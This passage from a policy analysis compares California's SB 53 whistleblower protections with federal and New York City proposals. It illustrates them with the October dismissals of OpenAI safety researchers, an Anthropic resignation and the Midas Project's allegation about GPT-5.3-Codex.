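OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. The researchers' explanation is plausible for an investigation the company had to organise quickly, but OpenAI may have evidence it has not published. On 29 October the House Democrats were still asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule, punished people for work it had previously allowed, or did some of both.

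### Why telling METR is not a protected disclosure

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, because they are private organisations and the law lists only public authorities as outside recipients. The uncertainty about the facts matters less to this question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and that the law probably should not protect them.

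All three researchers worked on safety, so they were very probably covered employees. But this would not have protected them if they were dismissed for what they told an outside organisation. New York's section 740 would not have protected such a disclosure either.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. This defence does not depend on whistleblower law, because if OpenAI had authorised the communication, he did not need a statute to permit it. But an at-will employer can still dismiss someone over a misunderstanding about authority.

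The researchers could have a claim if they had also raised a protected concern inside OpenAI and that concern contributed to their dismissal. Balesni's conversations with senior executives might qualify if he told them that a planned model posed a catastrophic danger or would violate the company's framework. The researchers' letter does not describe any such specific warning. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. A court would need evidence of what they reported and why OpenAI fired them. The letter does not mention a lawsuit or ask for their jobs back.

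The Right to Warn letter called for employees to be able to raise concerns with independent expert organisations, and METR is one of these. Even the broadest drafts of SB 53 did not list such organisations as permitted recipients, so restoring the provisions that legislators cut in September 2025 would not have protected these disclosures.

There is a reasonable case for leaving evaluators off the list of recipients for protected disclosures. A private group does not have a public agency's legal duties, and a law that protected disclosures to any organisation concerned with AI safety would let employees disclose to almost anyone. Legislators could instead approve particular evaluators and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. This would suit AI better than the present list, because evaluators often understand technical warnings better than government lawyers do.

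For now, the companies decide how much access evaluators have. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. In November, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help employees avoid accidental breaches, but the company would still write them and could change them.

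### The response from Congress

Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the dismissals "outrageous" and said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. He had already been pressing the company about the Hugging Face incident. In September, according to his office, he told OpenAI that its first response was insufficient because it had not released the activity logs he had requested.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. They asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

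The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term may turn out to be fair in ordinary speech, but it does not mean the law protects them. The promise the lawmakers requested would go further than SB 53 if it covered information given to outside groups. It would depend on the company's goodwill, as did the promises OpenAI made to former staff in 2024.

SB 53 may not protect employees who answer the lawmakers' questions by reporting directly to a member of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body conducting an inquiry, but an informal message to one representative's office may not qualify. An employee would be safer sending the information to the Attorney General as well, provided it concerned a violation or danger that the law covers.

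### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mission Local reported at the time that an Anthropic researcher had quit over concerns about AI safety, and that the company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February.

SB 53 gives little protection to someone in Coxon's position, because it does not cover public statements. A general concern about where AI is heading would not qualify even if Coxon had sent it to the Attorney General, because the law requires a specific danger caused by the employer's activities. An employee who leaves voluntarily also has no dismissal to challenge, unless the employer made working conditions so bad that a court would treat the resignation as forced. Mission Local reported nothing to suggest that this happened.

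Coxon did not need a whistleblower law to resign or to state an opinion. The main legal risk to a departing employee who speaks publicly comes from contracts, and SB 53 does little to reduce it. An employee offered the exit terms that Daniel Kokotajlo refused would still depend mainly on the company's policy and general contract law for protection.

Employees who speak publicly and stay in their jobs take a greater risk. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower AI development. SB 53 would not protect a signatory dismissed for signing, though other employment laws might. In practice, the number of signatories probably protects them more than the statute does, since no company could easily replace hundreds of technical staff at once.

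A resignation may draw attention to a danger, but it also removes a witness from the company. An employee who knows of a specific breach could report it to the state before leaving and still criticise the company afterwards. SB 53 would protect the report, and the investigating official would have a source inside the company until the employee left.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own safety framework required.

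OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company told Fortune (2026) that the model had completed its full testing process. It based its conclusion about the model's autonomy on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode rejected this explanation and accused the company of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan.

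An outside group made the allegation, but section 1102.5 would have protected any employee who made the same report to the state, even an engineer on another product. If a court later accepted the company's interpretation of its framework, the employee would still have been protected as long as the mistake was reasonable.

An insider could also have provided much better evidence. The Midas Project could compare the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model, but it could not see how the experts reached their judgement, whether any of them disagreed, or whether the company settled on its interpretation of the framework before the release or only after the criticism. Those facts could show whether OpenAI had made a defensible judgement or invented an excuse.

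Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that SB 53 gives employees real protection. It also shows how much that protection depends on the wording of a company's promises. OpenAI now keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents, so an employee with a similar suspicion would have to check which one contained the promise.

### Evidence of the law in use

There is very little public evidence that employees have used SB 53. The two OpenAI employees who gave early warnings took them to executives, and the three dismissed researchers do not mention a report to the Attorney General in their letter. Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI does not test the new provisions either.

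Employees may still be using the law, because a report that worked as intended might never become public. SB 53 exempts their reports from public records requests. A company might fix the problem after an anonymous internal complaint, or the Attorney General might use a tip without revealing that it existed. The public cases are therefore biased toward people who went outside the protected channels.

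Company policies are easier to observe. OpenAI's January 2026 policy goes further than SB 53 in several ways, but the October dismissals show the limits of such a policy. A safety researcher may know how to contact the state but still be unsure what she can say to METR, even if she works with it every week.

It is also uncertain how well companies are following the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark suggests that even a legislator who helped shape the law could not tell from the available information, though it is not evidence of violations. Employees could help to show whether companies are complying.

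California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and issued a subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee with relevant information can now approach two agencies that are already investigating, though critics of SB 53 had doubted that officials would act on warnings. Neither investigation shows that the Attorney General could stop a dangerous activity that broke no law.

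The first official figures should come from the Attorney General's annual summary of employee reports, which the law requires from January 2027. Because the summary will be anonymous and aggregated, it may not reveal which companies the reports concerned or whether anyone suffered retaliation. It also covers reports under SB 53's new chapter, so it may leave out employees who reported a breach under section 1102.5. A low number could mean that companies were behaving well, that staff did not trust the state, or that most people with something to report were not covered employees.

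## Federal bills and New York City's proposal compared with SB 53

Several proposals would protect people and warnings that SB 53 does not cover. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the strongest in Congress, would cover contractors and would not require the reported danger to be catastrophic. Another federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would offer weaker protection and override some state AI laws. New York City's proposal would pay rewards to AI whistleblowers, which neither SB 53 nor the federal proposals would do.

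### The proposals and their progress

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced his bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), as S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R.3460. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the chair of the Senate committee that handles the bill to support it. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, describes both versions as pending. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

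In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Tech Policy Press considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote because Congress treats that bill as must-pass. But senators file many more amendments than the Senate considers. The Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 100 amendments to this bill on 23 June alone, and they "lie on the table" until a senator calls them up.

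Obernolte also wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Section 113 copies much of Grassley's bill but changes what workers can report.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers are more willing to regulate AI but warns that they might not do it quickly.

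Illinois has already passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Like SB 53, it requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, any new bill to change SB 53's employee protections will have to wait for the next legislative session, which opens on 7 December 2026.

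| | SB 53's employee chapter | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Frontier developers' employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employer's current and former employees and independent contractors | Same as Grassley's bill |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law related to AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of federal law related to AI, and possibly substantial and specific dangers |
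| Recipients | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, and certain managers and colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, members of Congress, and certain managers and colleagues | Same as Grassley's bill |
| Remedies | A lawsuit, temporary court orders and legal fees, with no list of damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages and legal fees | Same as Grassley's bill |
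| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required | Not required |

### A lower danger standard

Grassley's bill would protect workers who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to certain dangers from AI. The danger must be "substantial and specific" and threaten national security or public health or safety, but the bill doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or list how the harm must happen. Workers need only reasonably believe that they are reporting such a failure.

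The two San Francisco testers who found that a model could help someone kill 40 people with a toxic chemical have no claim under California's whistleblower statutes. Under Grassley's bill, both the employee and the freelancer would probably have one, because their manager knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the words "appropriately respond" force the whistleblower to establish both a danger and an inadequate response. A company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The reasonable belief standard should soften this problem, but timing could also be an issue. If a tester finds a danger in the morning and tells her supervisor that afternoon, nobody has yet had time to respond. A company that dismissed her the next day could argue that she had not reported a failure to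 respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, which seems the right solution.

The bill also covers any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means, even if no further harm follows. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint that OpenAI was vulnerable to foreign espionage would closely fit this description. Under SB 53, an employee with the same complaint has to connect it to a catastrophe or a broken commitment.

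Grassley's bill is narrower than California law in one respect, because it covers breaches of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported only that a company had ignored its SB 53 framework would still depend on California's statutes. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws to the bill. Without that change, the bill would supplement SB 53 well but could not replace it.

Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft is harder to interpret. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it protects only people who report a violation of federal law, and calls this a serious defect. The draft's definition of "AI violation" supports his reading. But the section also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court could conclude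 that the draft extends this protection to private AI workers, or that the reference adds nothing for them because the paragraphs were written for government staff. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix the problem, which would take only one explicit sentence.

Both federal texts would protect workers who report to any member of Congress. OpenAI employees who wanted to answer the House Democrats' questions about the October dismissals would no longer be unsure whether the law allowed them to report to a representative's office. Neither text would protect a disclosure to METR or a journalist.

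Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were likely to be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Their proposal resembles the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle but has clearer conditions. The Whistleblower Protection Act can already protect federal employees who speak to the press, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States.

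### Contractors and outside evaluators

Independent contractors in California would gain the most from either federal text, since both SB 53 and section 1102.5 exclude them. The federal texts would protect contractors whatever their role, even after the work ends. They would also apply to any employer in commerce, so a worker would not have to find out how much computing power the company had used.

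Tech Policy Press presents the coverage of contractors as an improvement in the defence amendment, but Grassley's original bill already included it.

Grassley's bill would leave people who test models without being paid by the developer exposed to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an evaluation organisation that tests an AI company's model under an unpaid partnership. The bill would stop the evaluation organisation from firing her for telling the government about the model, because the report need not concern her own employer. It would not clearly stop the AI company, which has no employment relationship with her, from ending the partnership or revoking her access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

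The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 corporate fraud law, shows how much such definitions can matter. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and another senator that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the act also protected contractors' employees. The figures do not include how many of the dismissed cases had merit, but they show that employers can defeat claims on coverage before anyone examines the alleged retaliation.

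### Double back pay and the route to court

Back pay is the money an employee would have earned if the employer had not retaliated. Both federal texts would double it, so someone with a $250,000 salary who was out of work for two years would receive $1 million instead of $500,000, plus interest. The doubling is meant to compensate employees for a long dispute and to make retaliation more expensive.

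Double back pay may do less for AI researchers than for most workers. Courts usually subtract what an employee earned elsewhere in the meantime, and a researcher in demand may soon find another job. The award would also be smaller if a court counted only cash pay and left out equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Doubling only the cash part would give an engineer roughly one year's usual pay for each year out of work.

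The engineer could seek the lost equity as compensatory damages, but Gitau and colleagues say that courts have often treated such losses as speculative. They recommend naming equity in the back pay clause. In a Tech Policy Press article, three of the four writers also ask Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That would directly address the threat OpenAI made in its exit agreements.

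Under the federal bills, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury. The bills' procedure comes from an aviation whistleblower law, whose rules on proof resemble California's.

The federal bills borrow their complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to make the initial complaint to the Labor Department. The bills allow up to six years, and sometimes longer, to bring a court case, so an employee who relied on that period could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the right to sue. Congress should set a longer deadline for the initial complaint.

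Both federal texts also prevent employers from using a contract to force these claims into arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Employees could still choose arbitration, which is often quicker and cheaper than a trial but can keep evidence of a dangerous product out of public view. Congress is much better placed than California to provide this protection, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that forbid mandatory arbitration agreements.

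SB 53 offers better protection in emergencies because a covered employee can ask a judge for a temporary order while a case continues. Gitau and colleagues want Grassley's bill to include something similar. The aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement after an initial investigation, but that may come too late for an employee who needs access to a model before its release. Gitau and colleagues would also copy the rule in California's SB 497 that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report counts as retaliation unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

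### Rule 21F-17 and silencing agreements

Under Grassley's bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights, so a company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a worker who made a protected report. But according to Tech Policy Press, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

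Securities law deals with this problem by penalizing companies for the agreement itself. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010, forbids any action to impede someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A company can break the rule by asking employees to sign a contract that requires them to get its permission before contacting the SEC, even if the company never enforces the contract and the SEC finds no employee who kept quiet because of it. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule.

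The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. These cases show that the agency takes the rule seriously, but also that companies were still using such clauses more than a decade after the SEC banned them, so the rule has at best reduced the problem.

SB 53 already includes part of this approach, because it bans both making and enforcing contracts that block protected reports. Its text is stronger than Grassley's bill on this point. But SB 53's $1 million civil penalty does not cover such contracts, so enforcement may depend on a lawsuit by the same employee the contract was meant to deter from speaking.

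Gitau and colleagues propose that Grassley's bill ban any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. Companies might object that this would punish them for badly worded contracts that silenced nobody. They could avoid most of the risk by stating plainly in the agreement that it does not restrict reports to the government. The bill has no civil penalty, so the ban would work better if an agency could fine violators. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

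### Rewards and New York City's proposal

SB 53 and the federal bills compensate whistleblowers only for retaliation, so someone who exposes a serious problem and faces no retaliation receives nothing. New York City's proposal would change this by offering rewards to AI whistleblowers.

The best-known American model for whistleblower rewards is the SEC's programme, which pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money the agency collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Supporters of rewards can argue that a whistleblower risks a career, while a retaliation claim recovers only the losses the employee can prove. Tech Policy Press points out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. A reward could therefore reach the unpaid academics and independent evaluators whom employment law does not protect.

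One argument against rewards is that they could encourage people to collect confidential material in the hope of a payment, which companies feared when they pressed for a narrower SB 53. Rewards could also bring in many weak tips that officials lack the expertise to sort. An employee might bypass an internal channel that could have fixed the problem quickly, or wait for a small breach to become a more valuable one. A company's lawyers could also tell a jury that the whistleblower reported the problem for the money. The SEC answers some of these objections by paying only for information that leads to a successful case, but this does not remove the temptation to wait.

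For AI, the main difficulty is funding the rewards. At the SEC's percentages, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, much less than the roughly $1.7 million that Daniel Kokotajlo's equity was worth. Warnings about lawful dangers, which existing law protects least, would earn no reward because they would lead to no penalty.

A city could pay rewards from its own budget, including for warnings about dangers that break no law, but its officials would have to decide which warnings deserved money. New York City also has no power to penalise a company for violating SB 53, and most staff of the leading developers work in California. Rewards might usefully add to protection from retaliation, but they would be a poor substitute for it, because a researcher who could lose her job immediately cannot rely on a payment that might arrive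 years later.

### Whether one federal rule should replace state laws

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so SB 53 would remain in force alongside it. The Great American AI Act draft would override, or "preempt", some state laws for three years, and most of the opposition to the draft concerns this preemption.

According to WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, President Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" to replace a patchwork of state rules. The draft describes AI development as a matter of national economic significance that requires uniform federal oversight. Bullock also argues that a federal agency could write detailed rules and set minimum standards for safety frameworks, whereas California has no realistic way to make xAI publish more than its current cursory framework. He would accept federal rules on transparency, incident reporting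 and audits that replaced only the equivalent state rules.

He opposes the draft as written because its preemption clause is too broad. The clause's key phrase, "specifically regulating", does not appear in existing preemption laws, so nobody can be sure how courts would apply it. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the clause could nullify many laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. The draft lets states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it, and ARI points out that developers do the core safety work before deployment.

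Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An earlier attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

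In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and its allies supported Grassley's bill but wrote that federal whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". They argued that preemption without strong federal standards was simply deregulation.

The case for a single national rule is weaker for retaliation than for transparency. A company has to do the work twice if two states demand different safety reports, but it can comply with two states' bans on retaliation by not punishing whistleblowers. Employees have an interest in national coverage, since their rights now depend on where they work, but Congress can provide that by setting a minimum that states can exceed.

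### What the draft would do to SB 53's employee provisions

The draft's preemption clause, section 121, mentions neither SB 53 nor whistleblowers. It would prevent states and their political subdivisions, including cities, from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" means a developer's actions before it deploys a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause spares laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after deployment. Its effect would differ for each part of California's protections:

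- **Section 1102.5** would survive, because it applies to employers in every industry. New York's section 740 would survive for the same reason.
- **SB 53's transparency rules** would probably lose much of their force. Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to have its greatest effect on frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.
- **SB 53's employee chapter** could go either way. It regulates how a company treats its staff, which is not among the listed acts of development. But it applies only to frontier developers, so it is not a general law, and a company could argue that its purpose is to police development.

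The first argument about the employee chapter seems stronger, because a ban on retaliation does not regulate how a company trains or tests a model. An employee would still face the risk that a court would disagree. If the sponsors want the chapter to remain in force, they should add an exception for state whistleblower laws.

Even if the chapter survived, employees could no longer base their reports on breaches of SB 53 rules that the draft had overridden. Section 111 of the draft would largely replace those rules with similar federal ones. The server engineer who discovered that her company had skipped a promised test could then report a federal violation, and both section 1102.5 and section 113 would protect her. Bullock thinks section 113 adds little because state laws already protect reports of lawbreaking. That is mostly true for employees in California, but contractors there have no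 such protection.

If a court struck down the employee chapter, safety staff would lose the anonymous channel, the monthly updates, the notices of their rights and the temporary court orders. They would also lose California's only explicit protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, and section 113 might not replace that protection.

The preemption clause and the federal transparency rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. California could then enforce SB 53 in full again. Section 113's federal protection against retaliation has no expiry date, but workers would have fewer federal AI rules whose violations they could report.
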